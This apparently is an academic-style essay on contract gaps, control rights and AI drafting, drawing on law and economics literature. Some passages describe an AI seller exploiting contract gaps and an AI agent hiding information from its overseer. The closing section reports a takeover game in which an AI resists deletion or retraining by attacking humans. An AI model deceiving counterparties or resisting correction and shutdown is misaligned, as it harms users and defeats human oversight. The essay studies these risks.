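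The article protects people from surprises by their own systems. It would help a company whose chatbot accidentally offered a car for a dollar, if the customer should have realised the offer was a mistake. It would not help the shop owner, because she used no automated system and it was the seller's system that surprised her. It might help her if she had sent a weaker AI to negotiate and it had accepted something absurd. Even then, the parties can agree to exclude the article, and the better drafter could write that exclusion into the contract.

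The Model Law does not require a seller to disclose anything about its system, but it preserves any duty to do so under other laws. Because legislation may be slow to arrive, the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, developed jointly with UNCITRAL, offers terms that companies can adopt in the meantime.

The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a US model statute, includes rules on "electronic agents". According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it. One rule protects individuals who make an error while dealing with somebody else's electronic agent, for example by ordering 100 mugs instead of one. Under the version in the Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error*, they can undo the effect of the error if the agent gave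 them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. Under the D.C. Code (2001), the rule "may not be varied by agreement", so the seller cannot remove this protection in its terms.

Stern and Greenwood think that customers could also use the rule when a shopping agent makes the error, such as booking a trip to Paris, France, instead of Paris, Texas. This is uncertain because the rule refers to an error "made by the individual". The rule fits the shop owner's case even less well. She ordered what she meant to order, and a confirmation screen would not have told her about the tax rule.

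### The case against intervention

Posner defends profiting from superior knowledge on the ground that people would not bother to learn things if they had to give away the benefit. This argument is most convincing for knowledge that creates value, but in Tirole's example, whatever the seller gains by hiding the gap comes from the buyer. The argument is also weaker if an AI can find a gap at almost no cost. Its developer may have spent billions of dollars on the model, but can earn that back in many other ways.

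Courts may also make mistakes that people exploit. A buyer who knowingly accepted a risk in return for a low price could later claim that she had never thought of it. Cohen warns that a party who regrets a contract may use the courts opportunistically, and that judges often cannot tell what the parties intended. If courts regularly imposed duties that sellers had not agreed to, sellers would charge everyone more, including customers who would have preferred a cheaper and riskier deal. Cohen concludes that neither reading the text strictly nor looking broadly at its context is always better.

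Another objection is that protecting people from their own oversights makes them careless. Posner took this seriously even while condemning sharp dealing, and remarked that courts do not usually excuse a party for failing to read its contract. The shop owner, though, could read every clause twice and still miss the gap. But if good AI reviewers become cheap, a court might ask why she did not have one check the draft.

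## How does a judge work out what a missing term should say?

A judge who has to supply a missing term usually asks what the two parties would have agreed, and looks for clues in the rest of the contract. This helps whoever wrote the rest, because the judge may conclude from a long, careful draft that nothing is missing, or from a one-sided draft that the missing term would have been one-sided too.

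### The house with the leaking roof

In *Loopholes*, Chung and Fortnow retell a story that economists like to use in class. Sanford doesn't trust his builder, so he writes a contract with a long list of requirements for his new house. He forgets to mention the roof, and it leaks. He refuses to pay, but the builder wins in court. The judge explains that a leaking roof would normally be unacceptable, but that anyone who wrote such a detailed contract must have thought about leaks and decided to put up with them.

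An old rule of interpretation, that naming some things excludes the rest, supports this judge. Chung and Fortnow argue that real judges don't apply the rule mechanically. They first do an "awareness check", asking whether the drafter had probably thought of the case at hand. If so, they treat the silence as a decision, and otherwise they use their own judgment.

One of Chung and Fortnow's examples is an 1892 case about a New York church that had hired a pastor from England. A federal statute banned bringing in foreign workers under contract, with exceptions for actors, artists, lecturers, singers and domestic servants, but not for pastors. The Supreme Court ruled for the church anyway, because it thought the lawmakers of such a religious country could not have meant to keep pastors out. Chung and Fortnow concede that the judges may simply have favoured religion.

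The check can also help a company with a carefully drafted contract. The aluminium producer ALCOA agreed to a long-term price tied partly to a published index of wholesale prices, and its costs then rose faster than the index. The formula still produced a price, so no price term was missing. But in 1980 a judge accepted that the faster rise in costs was an unforeseen contingency and relieved ALCOA of the agreed terms.

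### Why listing more can protect less

Chung and Fortnow built their model to examine an argument that James Iredell, later a Supreme Court justice, made in 1788. He opposed adding a bill of rights to the American Constitution because listing some rights would imply that the government could infringe all the others. The model also applies to Sanford's house.

Suppose a house can have many harmless quirks and either one or two kinds of serious defect, with equal probability. Half of all disputes concern a serious defect and half concern a quirk. Sanford has thought of one serious defect and doesn't know whether there is another. He can list the one he knows or write only that the house must have no unacceptable defects.

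The judge has to enforce whatever the contract lists. She can accept or reject any other complaint at once, or she can study it, which gives the right answer with probability p but takes effort worth e to her. Studying a complaint therefore costs her, in errors and effort together,

(1 − p) + e

Let p be 0.9 and e be 0.15, so the total is 0.25. If the contract lists nothing, deciding without study would be wrong half the time, so the judge studies every complaint. If the contract lists a defect, a complaint about anything else probably concerns a quirk. Rejecting all such complaints would be wrong at most about one time in five, so she rejects them without study.

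| Sanford's contract | What the judge does with an unlisted complaint | Disputes she decides wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Lists nothing | Studies it | 10% |
| Lists the defect he knows | Rejects it | 12.5% |
| Lists the defect he knows, and study takes almost no effort | Studies it | 6.25% |

The 12.5% comes from the second defect. It has an even chance of existing, and if it does, a quarter of all disputes are about it. Sanford therefore does better by leaving out the defect he knows about, even if writing it down costs almost nothing. Chung and Fortnow prove that for some values of p and e, including these, this is the only equilibrium.

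Listing the defect and adding that the list is not exhaustive provably does not solve the problem. The added sentence would make the judge study unlisted complaints only if it convinced her that Sanford had not thought about the house very thoroughly. But a more thorough drafter would want the same careful treatment and could add the same sentence just as easily, so the judge learns nothing from it and goes on rejecting unlisted complaints.

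This result assumes that the judge is free to ignore the sentence. A real judge might feel bound by it, in which case the sentence would work. The result also assumes that study burdens the judge but not Sanford. If e were 0.02, she would study unlisted complaints even under a detailed contract, and Sanford could safely list what he knew. A tool that made it easier for judges to fill gaps could therefore protect people like him.

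### Whose awareness would the judge check?

Chung and Fortnow don't discuss AI, but their model suggests a danger for people who use it to write contracts. Someone whose AI assistant produces a 200-page draft appears to have thought of everything. If a problem she never considered then arises, a judge might infer that she had accepted the risk. That inference would be even less fair if the other side's AI had written the contract and she had only read it.

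A seller's AI could encourage this mistake. Chung and Fortnow point out that a contract can list many contingencies and prescribe the same thing for each. One sentence would have the same effect, but the long version makes the parties look well informed. An AI could pad a contract this way so that a court would take the contract's one important omission for a deliberate choice, as the New York judges did with Mitel's loan agreement.

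Judges might adapt, though. Once anybody can generate 200 pages in a minute, a long list of terms will no longer show careful thought, and a contract's length will be little evidence of what the human had in mind. A judge could then run the awareness check on each party separately, and treat a silence as a decision only by the party that had seen the problem. She would need evidence of what the AI had noticed, which is hard to get.

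### Can a reader recover a term that is not there?

If the judge decides that the parties did not settle the point, she must still find a term. Scholars have long assumed that the rest of the contract is poor evidence of what that term would have been. Arbel and Hoffman tested this by hiding a term in each of three real contracts from court files. They described a dispute that the hidden term would have resolved and asked readers to pick the right outcome from four options. The readers were 465 members of the public, 77 law students, 48 lawyers and judges, and six language models, which they ran 20 times each.

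In one contract, a rapper had to cancel a show after an injury. The hidden term gave his agency its commission anyway, unless its own gross negligence had caused the cancellation. Only 32% of lay readers guessed this. In another, an injured worker hired a law firm for a share of whatever he recovered, and the next day he accepted $60,000 from his employer without consulting the firm. The hidden term gave the firm its full share, and 71% of lay readers guessed correctly. In the third, a tea company told its supplier it expected to need 110,000 extra bottles, then refused to take them. The hidden term let the supplier charge for bottles it had made based on a forecast. Many lawyers assumed only signed purchase orders would count, and they did worse on this contract than the lay readers.

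Overall, the models scored 88%, the lawyers 59% and the lay readers 55%. Arbel and Hoffman then changed what the models could see, and later repeated the test on 119 other commercial contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026.

| What the models had to work with | Right answers |
|---|---|
| The three original contracts | 88% |
| Only the titles of those contracts | 68% |
| The same contracts, rewritten to favour the other side | 60% |
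| The 119 further contracts | 87% |
| Those where the hidden term was the usual one | 93.6% |
| Those where the hidden term reversed the usual one | 59.8% |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the models did well even on unusual terms. They can't have relied on memory alone. Two of the models had finished training before 112 of the 119 contracts became public, and those two did as well as the others. But much of the models' success came from knowing what such contracts normally say. Without the text, they did no worse on the law firm's contract or the bottle contract, and their accuracy fell almost to chance only on the agency's contract. Arbel and Hoffman estimate that general expectations explain about two-thirds of the models' success and the wording of the particular contract about one-third.

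Even that third may be a little generous, because part of the hidden term was still visible. Under another section of the agency's contract, a cancellation did not affect the agency's right to commission. Details were also harder to get right than outcomes. When a follow-up question asked about the limits or the amount of each payment, the models answered both the original question and the follow-up correctly 54% of the time, compared with 26% for people. In the bottle case, the models correctly said in 84 runs that the tea company had to pay, but gave the wrong price every time.

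All six models failed on the same five of the 119 contracts, each of which had reversed a common rule. One let a company pass on its licence to anyone without the owner's consent. Arbel and Hoffman treat the 59.8% as suggestive because they used a model to sort the terms into usual and unusual.

### What would a model find in a one-sided contract?

Arbel and Hoffman think their method works best for terms that the parties agreed on but didn't write down, or would have agreed on if they had thought about them. They don't claim much for it where the parties would have disagreed. A seller that saw a gap and wanted to keep it would have disagreed with the buyer, so the method was not designed for that case. But the court might not know that the seller saw the gap, and the model would still give an answer.

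A model's answer would probably favour the party who drafted the contract. Arbel and Hoffman explain that the terms of a contract are clues to one another, because the price reflects who bears the risks, and the division of risks affects the rules on excuses and termination. When they rewrote the contracts to favour the other side, the models' predictions shifted towards that side too. Suppose an AI pea seller writes 40 clauses that each put some risk on the buyer, and leaves out hurricanes. A model asked to supply the missing term would probably put that risk on the buyer as well. The seller might have insisted on that, but if the buyer had thought of hurricanes, she might have demanded a lower price or bought her peas elsewhere.

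Even an accurate answer can favour the more experienced party. In two of the three original contracts, the hidden term benefited the side that makes such agreements for a living (the talent agency and the law firm), so a reader who correctly recovered the term had to rule for that side.

The models chose the usual term too often when they read the rewritten contracts, and this tendency might protect the buyer somewhat. It was a mistake in the experiment, but the usual term may be the fairest one available for someone who never thought about the problem. To get a different answer, the seller would have to tilt the text more openly, which might alert the buyer. Or, before sending the buyer anything, an AI seller could privately test thousands of drafts on the kind of model a court was likely to consult, and adjust the surrounding clauses until the model filled the gap the way the seller wanted.

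### Could a contract name the model that will interpret it?

Arbel and Hoffman would leave the decision to the judge but let either side offer a model's prediction as evidence, provided that side disclosed the model, version, prompt and settings. The other side could run its own query, and the judge would weigh both results and give reasons.

Another proposal is a "choice of model" clause, in which the parties agree in advance which model will fill gaps in the contract and how. Contracts already adopt outside standards in a similar way, such as the financial industry's standard definitions for derivatives. Before signing, both sides could run the draft through the chosen model to see how it would fill each gap. If they both saw the term it predicted and left the gap alone, they would come close to having agreed to that term.

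This could work well between equals. But a far more capable AI might test 5,000 contingencies, while the human on the other side tests only the dozen she could think of. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that a model could also generate the contingencies, which would help her if it were nearly as good at thinking of them as the other side. They accept that a party may dislike a prediction and sign anyway, hoping that the problem never arises. Courts would then have to rely on doctrines such as good faith.

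The stronger side could also write this clause to its own advantage. A seller could name a model whose behavior it had studied, or even one made by its own company. If the clause doesn't specify a version, Arbel and Hoffman would read it as covering later versions too. A developer could then change the meaning of its old contracts by retraining its model. The parties could specify a version instead, but companies withdraw old models, so the chosen one might no longer exist when a court needed it.

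Naming several models would help less than one might expect, because the models in the experiment tended to make the same mistakes. All of them got five of the contracts wrong, and on two of those they all chose the same wrong answer. Arbel and Hoffman would also not use the method on unusual one-off deals unless the parties had asked for it, because it could miss the parties' particular circumstances. They are more willing to use it on consumer contracts. The main alternative there is to survey consumers about their expectations, which consumers have learned from the contracts that companies already give them.

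### Do the models give the same answer twice?

*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) reran an example from Arbel and Hoffman's earlier work. A prenuptial agreement measured the length of the marriage up to the day either spouse filed for divorce. The wife filed, withdrew the filing, and filed again several years later. Millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. Results from the model Arbel and Hoffman used favored the second filing by more than 100 to 1. Results from a later version by the same company favored the first by more than 2 to 1, but this reversed when the answer began with slightly different words.

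Those models are now old, but the legal scholar Jonathan Choi found similar problems in newer ones. According to *Not ready for the bench* (2025), he generated 2,000 rewordings of each of five legal questions and found that the models' answers were unreliable in ways that differed between models.

Arbel and Hoffman reply that Choi measured how much the answers varied, not how often the verdict changed. They calculate from his figures that GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3% of the rewordings for two of the questions, between 2% and 9% for a third, and between 28% and 52% for the other two. They add that all five questions came from hard appeal cases, and that individual people vary about as much as models do when they judge the meanings of words.

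This is a reasonable defence of using models in routine disputes. It is less reassuring for a human facing a far more capable AI, because a gap worth exploiting is likely to produce a hard case. If rewording the question changes the verdict a third of the time, a party that can try thousands of wordings will show the court one that gives the verdict it wants. The human can submit her own wording, but her weaker assistant may not find the most persuasive one.

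Grimmelmann and colleagues also object that nobody can tell whether a model's interpretation is correct, because there is no agreed standard to compare it with. The hidden-term experiment partly answers this objection, since the researchers knew what the parties had written. But if one party never imagined a contingency, there is no hidden term to check the answer against. Arbel and Hoffman admit they aren't sure whether the terms that parties leave out resemble the ones they write down.

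Grimmelmann and colleagues aren't satisfied with choice-of-model clauses either. If the wording of a question can change the model's answer, the parties would have to agree on the wording for each possible dispute, and they might as well settle the disputes themselves. Grimmelmann and colleagues do accept models' answers as evidence submitted by a party, because the other side can challenge them in court. Arbel and Hoffman largely agree with them on this point.

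### Should courts leave gaps alone?

Some scholars think courts should not supply missing terms at all. As Arbel and Hoffman recount, Alan Schwartz and Robert Scott argue that a court facing a true gap has no words to interpret, so it must develop its own rule. Schwartz and Scott see virtually no evidence that courts seriously investigate the commercial context, and little reason to think they would succeed if they tried. Scott has argued separately that courts should enforce clear terms literally and refuse to complete agreements the parties deliberately left incomplete.

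Some evidence supports this pessimism. Arbel and Hoffman cite an experiment in which American federal judges received the same case file, except for a legally irrelevant change in the defendant's identity. The change shifted the proportion who upheld the earlier decision by 45 percentage points. They also cite Lisa Bernstein's research, which suggests that the trade customs that courts rely on may not consistently exist, even among merchants who know each other well.

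Judicial restraint in filling gaps suits companies better than it suits a human contracting with an AI. Companies can fix the problem in their next contract, as lenders did after the Serta deal, but the AI can always find another gap.

A court that refuses to fill a gap also favors one side, because the loss stays with whoever has already suffered it. In the bottle dispute, the supplier needed a court to make the tea company pay, so a refusal would have protected the tea company. If the pea buyer had paid in advance, a refusal would let the seller keep the money. An AI that writes the contract can arrange the payment dates and the control of the goods so that its own side rarely needs to sue. This would in effect give the AI the residual control rights, and a court that refused to fill gaps would let the AI decide what the contract left open.

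If a court filled gaps with the usual term for that kind of deal, whatever the surrounding text seemed to imply, an AI that drafted the contract would have less influence over how the gaps were filled. The AI could still replace the usual term, but only with a written clause, which the human would at least have a chance to notice.

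## Which contract terms protect the side that foresees less?

A human who cannot count on a court to fill the gaps in a contract can try to agree in advance on who will decide anything the contract leaves open. She can do this without knowing what the gaps are. But the right to decide is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the decision, so she will usually need other terms as well.

### What is the right to decide worth?

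In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) separated the specific rights a contract lists from the residual rights, which cover everything else. Their simplest example is a publisher who orders a fixed number of copies of a book under a contract that doesn't mention a second print run. If the book sells well, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print more. The publisher and printer will probably agree on a second run either way, since both can profit from it. But the printer gets more of the profit if he owns the press, because he can refuse.

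In this theory, which Hart and Moore extended in 1990, control also affects how much each side invests. Suppose a company's AI manages a shop's stock. Adapting the AI to the shop would cost the company 6 and create 10 of extra value. The contract cannot require this, because no court could tell whether the company had done it properly. If the shop owner controls how the shop uses the AI, she can refuse the adaptation until they agree on how to share the 10. An even split would give the company 5, which is less than the adaptation costs, so it doesn't invest and the two sides lose a net gain of 4. If the company had control, it could keep the whole 10 and would invest.

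It is still better for the shop owner to keep control if letting the AI make the decisions the contract leaves open has an expected loss of more than 4. A 1% chance that one of those decisions loses her 500 would be enough. Only losses that the two sides can't avoid by renegotiating count here, but she can't bargain over a decision she doesn't know about, and by the time she notices an irreversible one, it is too late to bargain.

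Human control may become cheaper as AI improves, because a far more capable AI might adapt itself to a shop for almost nothing. If adapting the AI cost 4 instead of 6, the company would do it for its share of 5, and the two sides would lose nothing from the owner's control.

Control also saves effort before signing. Bolton and Faure-Grimaud's *Satisficing Contracts* models two parties who need time to think through each transaction. The parties may leave some future transactions open and specify only who will decide them, so the party with control can put off thinking about them. A shop owner who can't assess 5,000 contingencies in advance may still be able to judge the three that occur.

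In practice, control comes largely from owning things. Grossman and Hart distinguish employed insurance agents from independent ones by who owns the client list. A shop owner would similarly want to own her sales records, customer list and accounts, and to reserve every right the contract doesn't expressly give away. A better drafter could get round this by asking for many specific rights, such as 300 small permissions that might each look harmless but could together leave her with very little.

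### When the AI makes the decision anyway

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows how someone can have the right to decide and hardly ever use it. In the model, a principal (here the human) hires an agent (here the AI) to find a good project. The human has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the AI has probability e. If the human knows, she picks the project she likes best. If only the AI knows, it recommends the project it likes best, and she approves it because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. The AI therefore makes the real decision with probability (1 − E)e. If the human understands 5% of the decisions and the AI understands 99%, the AI makes 0.95 × 0.99, or 94%, of them.

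Her profit then depends mostly on how far their interests agree. Aghion and Tirole measure this by α, the fraction of her best possible profit, B, that she can expect from the AI's favourite project. Leaving aside what it costs to learn about the projects, her average profit is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

If the AI had formal authority too, she would get eαB + (1 − e)EB. The table shows both when B is 100.

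| How far their interests agree (α) | Human has formal authority | AI has formal authority |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 89.6 | 89.2 |
| 0.5 | 52.0 | 49.6 |
| 0.1 | 14.4 | 10.0 |

The human's formal authority matters only when both she and the AI understand the projects, because that is the only case where she overrules a recommendation the AI could otherwise have carried out. In this example, that happens at most 5% of the time. Her authority is always worth less than 5 to her, while raising α from 0.1 to 0.9 is worth about 75.

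The model optimistically assumes that the AI's favourite project never harms the human. Aghion and Tirole also mention a case with three projects worth considering, one of which would lose her money. If the AI can prove what a project would do, and she can check the proof at no cost, she can refuse to approve anything until the AI has ruled out the harmful one. A contract could therefore make her approval depend on evidence about the worst outcomes, but this would fail if she couldn't follow the evidence.

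The human's authority might also make the AI less forthcoming. If the principal can overrule an agent, the agent has a reason to keep her from learning too much. In the model, such an agent helps the principal investigate only if β is greater than e. Here β is the fraction of its own best result that the agent can expect from the principal's favourite project, and e is the share of decisions the agent understands. An AI that understands 99% of the decisions would help only if β were above 0.99. An agent with formal authority always gains by sharing information, because the principal can't overrule it and may have a useful suggestion when the agent knows nothing. This assumes the agent cares only about its own benefit, so training an AI to be candid could change the result.

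The human can do better by concentrating on fewer decisions. Suppose she lets the AI handle reversible matters and requires her prior approval only for irreversible ones, and she then has time to understand 80% of the irreversible ones. The AI's real authority over them falls from 94% to about 20%. For reversible matters, Aghion and Tirole describe a looser arrangement in which the agent acts without approval and the principal can stop the project later at some cost. If stopping it costs her 20, she will stop it to avoid a loss of 50 but not a loss of 5.

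A better drafter could define "irreversible" narrowly or send her hundreds of requests a day. Aghion and Tirole find that overloaded principals approve many projects they would have rejected if they had understood them.

### Does cheap drafting leave less to decide?

If the right to decide protects the human so poorly, she might prefer a contract that leaves fewer decisions open. AI makes it cheap to write more clauses, but Thompson (2024) argues in *AI and the law* that this need not make contracts more complete, because AI also makes it cheaper to go to court, which leaves less reason to settle everything beforehand. Assuming the two effects are about equal in size, Thompson expects more complete contracts for large building projects, where any delay is expensive, and less complete ones for mass-produced consumer goods. But cheaper litigation is not much use to a human who never notices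 the gap in her contract.

*Contractibility Design* (Corrao, Flynn and Sastry, 2025) examines how detailed a contract should be when detail is costly. It distinguishes front-end costs, such as foreseeing contingencies and drafting, from back-end costs, such as proving what happened. It proves that any front-end cost, however small, makes a coarse contract best, meaning one that distinguishes only a limited number of cases. Back-end costs alone do not have this effect, even if they are large.

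In their main example, a buyer hires a contractor whose effort can be anything from 0 to 1. The contract lists certain levels of effort and a payment for each. Adding a level between two existing ones lets the buyer match the work more closely to what each contractor can do. But if the space between the existing levels is half as wide, the benefit of splitting it falls to about an eighth, while the drafting cost falls only to a quarter. At some point another level is not worth writing. The best number of levels is within one of

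1 + β² / (12ακ)

where κ is the front-end cost of distinguishing two levels of effort, α reflects how much contractors differ in productivity, and β (unrelated to the earlier β) reflects how quickly extra effort becomes harder. The table takes α and β as 1.

| Front-end cost (κ) | Levels in the best contract | Distance between levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 4 | 0.33 |
| 1/320 | about 28 | 0.04 |
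| 1/3,200 | about 268 | 0.004 |

When drafting is easy, the contract becomes much more detailed but never complete. The contractor does as little as he can without the buyer being able to prove a breach, so the gap between the levels of performance defined in the contract limits how much effort he can hold back. The best number of levels does not depend on how much the buyer values the work, which may help explain why billion-dollar contracts still contain phrases like "best efforts".

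This is reassuring about gaps caused by costly drafting, but it has little bearing on unforeseen contingencies, because the buyer in the model knows every possible level of effort and only has to decide which ones to distinguish. The buyer also writes the contract. An AI seller that wrote it would add detail where that helped the seller, and might allow a wide range of effort where it planned to do the minimum.

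In *Will AI Agents Make The Perfect Contract?*, Rinehart (2025) applies these results to AI and sees two practical obstacles to near-complete contracts. One is the familiar problem of proof, since an AI's logs or explanations may not satisfy a court. The other is that American states restrict who may draft legal documents for others, which a change in the law could fix.

Companies may also write contracts differently once their customers have AI. Hoffman's *The Decline (and Fall) of Contracts' Empire?* describes a New York tenant whose landlord raised her rent from $1,389 to $1,395 a few days after she complained about broken laundry machines. She had ChatGPT write a letter citing the state's rent code, and she got the machines fixed. Hoffman suggests that companies might respond to thousands of such letters by specifying everything, so that customers have no ambiguity to attack. Or they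 might write more vaguely, because an AI can easily find arguments against a clear exclusion, whereas a dispute over "reasonable wear and tear" depends on facts the customer may not have.

Hoffman guesses that companies will make the grounds for refusing a claim vaguer and the procedures for making one stricter, with short deadlines and demands for documents. This seems more plausible than a general move towards detail, because it gives the company an advantage in both parts of the contract. But Hoffman offers only anecdotes, not a count of clauses.

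He also expects outcomes to depend more on what companies know about their customers. He reports that fewer than 1% of Americans with a certain kind of health insurance appealed when insurers denied their claims in 2023, although most of those who did succeeded. An insurer's AI could use past claims to predict who won't appeal. A seller with this kind of foresight can exploit a contract gap that wouldn't survive in court by using it only against customers who will never sue.

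### Terms that don't have to name the gap

A cap on losses is useful because it applies whatever the cause. In the earlier example where the shop owner misjudged the risk, she paid 79.75 for the bookkeeping program and, half the time, another 42.5 to have it repaired. Suppose the contract limits her total payments for the program to 100. The seller can then charge at most 20.25 for the repair. The seller still profits from the repair, which costs it only 5, and the owner breaks even when a repair is needed. Her average result rises from −1 to about 10.

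She might get this cap without paying for it. She mistakenly estimates that she would never spend more than 87.25, so she thinks the cap costs the seller nothing. If the seller demands a higher price in return, that hints that the seller expects to charge her much more later.

A cap that is too tight can prevent repairs. With a limit of 84, only 4.25 would remain for a repair that costs 5, so the seller would leave the program broken. The seller could also bill her through another company, or split one large charge among several contracts with separate caps, much as J.Crew combined its exceptions. It might refuse to make the repair until she agreed to waive the cap. Like the option in the hold-up experiment, the cap works reliably only if the two sides can't renegotiate it. A legal rule that the parties can't change would be firmer than a contract clause.

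Short contracts and exit rights reduce the buyer's dependence on the seller. If the shop owner could hire another firm to solve her problem for 12, the seller could no longer charge her 17.5 for the repair in the milder version of the example. The right to leave also stops the seller from exploiting one gap in the contract after another for years. It doesn't undo a loss that has already happened, and it can make a single large betrayal more attractive, since the seller has less future business to protect. The best arrangement is probably a short contract that both sides expect to renew.

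An AI could weaken an exit right without changing the clause that grants it. It could store the shop's records in a format nobody else can read, or gradually take over tasks until no employee remembers how to do them. It could also draft the strict procedures Hoffman expects, such as a notice of termination that counts only if it arrives during one week of the year. The owner would therefore want regular copies of her data in a usable form, help with moving to another supplier, and a simple way to give notice.

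A broad standard, such as a duty not to defeat the purpose of the contract by any route, stops a supplier from relying on the letter of a detailed rule. *Rational Contract Design* (Thomas 2023) describes the traditional view that parties choose between vague standards and precise rules by weighing the cost of drafting now against the cost of enforcement later. With an AI supplier, the human customer also has to ask who can make better use of the vagueness. "In the supplier's reasonable judgment" is also a broad standard, but it lets the supplier decide and requires the customer to prove that the judgment was unreasonable.

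The same words can therefore help or hurt her, depending on whose conduct they govern and who has the facts. A standard protects her best if it restricts the AI's side and requires that side to keep records and explain what it did. A skilled drafter could still surround the standard with detailed rules and later argue that the parties had chosen those rules over the general duty, as Mitel did successfully. To prevent this, the contract would need to say that the standard overrides those rules. She would also have to watch for a clause naming the AI model that interprets the contract.

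A warranty that the seller knows of no undisclosed gap is aimed at strategic silence. In the milder example, a seller who sees the problem and says nothing earns 29.5 instead of 20. Suppose the price stays the same and a seller who breaks the warranty must refund the 17.5 the buyer paid for the repair. Silence is then unprofitable only if the buyer can prove the seller's knowledge in more than 54% of cases. If the contract set the compensation at 50, the buyer would need to succeed in only 19% of cases, though courts may refuse to enforce a sum so far above the buyer's actual loss.

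She could also learn something by asking for the warranty before she signs. She can't ask about a gap she has never imagined, but she can ask for a general promise, and a refusal would be informative even if she didn't know the reason for it.

The seller can most easily get around this warranty by truthfully saying that no human at the company knew of the problem. The warranty should therefore treat as known anything the company's AI would report if asked, and require the company to ask it before signing and keep the answer. The seller might then bury the serious problem in a long list. Requiring a list of the ten problems that would be most expensive for this particular customer, in order, would make that harder. If the AI omitted or misranked the worst problem, the customer would at least have a specific statement to challenge.

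### Should she have another AI read the draft?

An AI reviewer can catch gaps in a draft contract, up to the limit of its ability. Such a review is probably the most useful protection against ordinary unfairness, and it costs little. It protects less against a seller who has already tested the draft on the popular reviewers and kept only the gaps they miss.

A clean report can harm the owner if the seller is able to hide gaps from her reviewer. Suppose the bookkeeping contract has a 20% chance of containing a gap, and the owner believes her reviewer finds 90% of gaps. When the reviewer finds nothing, she lowers her estimate to about 2.4% and agrees to pay 79.63 instead of 77. If the seller has hidden any gap from the reviewer, the true chance is still 20%, and she overpays by 2.63. She can reduce this risk by not revealing which model she uses and by insisting on a discount or a cap even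 after a clean report.

The other side may also be able to block a user's AI. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies who should control an AI agent that works inside a user's account on somebody else's platform. One of its examples is the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity over AI shopping assistants. The user is already allowed to search and buy by hand, but her contract may not settle whether software can do so for her. A platform that can refuse the software has a residual control right over how she uses her account.

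Zhang and Xu compare three rules. The first lets the platform block any agent. The second lets the user send any agent she has authorized. The third, which they call certified delegation, requires the platform to admit any agent that meets standards on matters such as security, record-keeping and the user's power to withdraw permission, but lets it block the rest. Control over access changes what each side can get in bargaining. Suppose the user and her agent could produce a value of 6 without the platform's cooperation. In the model, a protected right to do so makes the user and the agent's maker each 1 better off and the platform 2 worse off, if nobody's investment changes.

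The platform also has legitimate reasons to object. An agent may overload its systems, make fraud harder to detect or expose other people's data. The second example, a dispute between WeChat and the AI assistant Doubao, involves private messages from people who never agreed to let an AI read them. The agent's maker bears only part of this harm, so it invests too little in preventing it.

In a simulation by Zhang and Xu, the loss compared with the best possible outcome was 19.5% under platform control, 17.5% under user control and 9.5% under certified delegation. They chose the numbers to show how the model works, and some of the reported outputs don't match their production formula, so the ranking deserves more weight than the percentages. Giving control to the user helped very little. Most of the improvement came from the certification standard, which made the maker invest nearly twice as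 much in the agent's abilities and safety. The maker might not meet that standard without a subsidy or lower fees.

A platform that wrote its own certification standard could also use it to exclude agents. Zhang and Xu want published standards, refusals based on evidence, and a right of appeal. These rules would matter more after signing than before, because a customer's AI may then need access to her account to see whether the other side is using a gap in the contract. To check a contract before signing, she can usually copy the text into any AI she likes.

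## Should AI systems be able to make contracts in their own name?

The case for letting AI systems make contracts in their own name is fairly good for small trades, where a gap in the contract does little harm. It is much weaker for long bargains over shutdown, resources or political power, whose terms neither side can write in advance. Under present law an AI is property, so whatever it agrees to binds the person or company using it. Hoffman's *Agentic...Zombies?* describes how Air Canada tried to avoid paying a refund its chatbot had promised by arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument and made the airline pay.

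### Can a language model mean what it agrees to?

Suppose one language model offers 1,000 widgets for $1,000 and another accepts. American law students learn an "objective theory" of contracts, which looks for outward signs of agreement rather than private intentions. Under that theory, the two models seem to have a contract. Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the “Objective” Theory of Contracts*, considers this result absurd and concludes that the theory must be wrong.

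Toomey doubts that the models' words mean anything, since neither model is trying to communicate. He also argues that the usual reasons for enforcing contracts, such as respect for people's choices, all depend on the mental states of persons. In his view, courts look at outward signs because they are good evidence of what people meant. In the American case *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a man could not escape selling his farm by saying that he had been drunk and bluffing. Toomey thinks that the man's intentions mattered, but that the court had no reason to trust his later account of them.

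Hoffman mostly accepts this theory but thinks the example is too easy, because real AI agents have people behind them. In one of his examples, a company's purchasing agent makes 12,000 purchases over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause requiring the company to cover certain supplier losses. On Monday the company takes the goods and pays the invoices. Nobody there knew about the clause, but the suppliers have relied on the deals, and a company that knowingly keeps the benefit of an unauthorized deal normally accepts its terms. Hoffman adds that if "my agent did it, not me" were a good defence, companies would use agents more recklessly and disclaim more.

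These replies justify holding the company to its AI's agreements, but they don't show that an AI with nobody behind it could bind itself. For that case, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, says in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* that AIs need only "act like they're able to make deals". This changes the purpose of the contract from honouring a choice to influencing behaviour. A human who shipped widgets to such an AI would also have relied on its promise, whether or not the AI meant anything by it.

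### How could small trades prevent a large conflict?

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue for giving AIs contract rights to protect people, whatever the AIs' moral status. They consider an AI of "moderate power", which humans cannot reliably control but which could not attack them without risk. Its goals partly conflict with its owner's, so the owner, who may legally delete or retrain it, has good reason to replace it with a better-aligned system. The AI expects this and has reason to resist. Threatening it with legal penalties would add little deterrence, because it already expects to be deleted or retrained.

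Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which either side can attack the other by trying to disempower it permanently. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down or retraining it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. The numbers are illustrative, and Salib and Goldstein accept that other assumptions would produce a different game.

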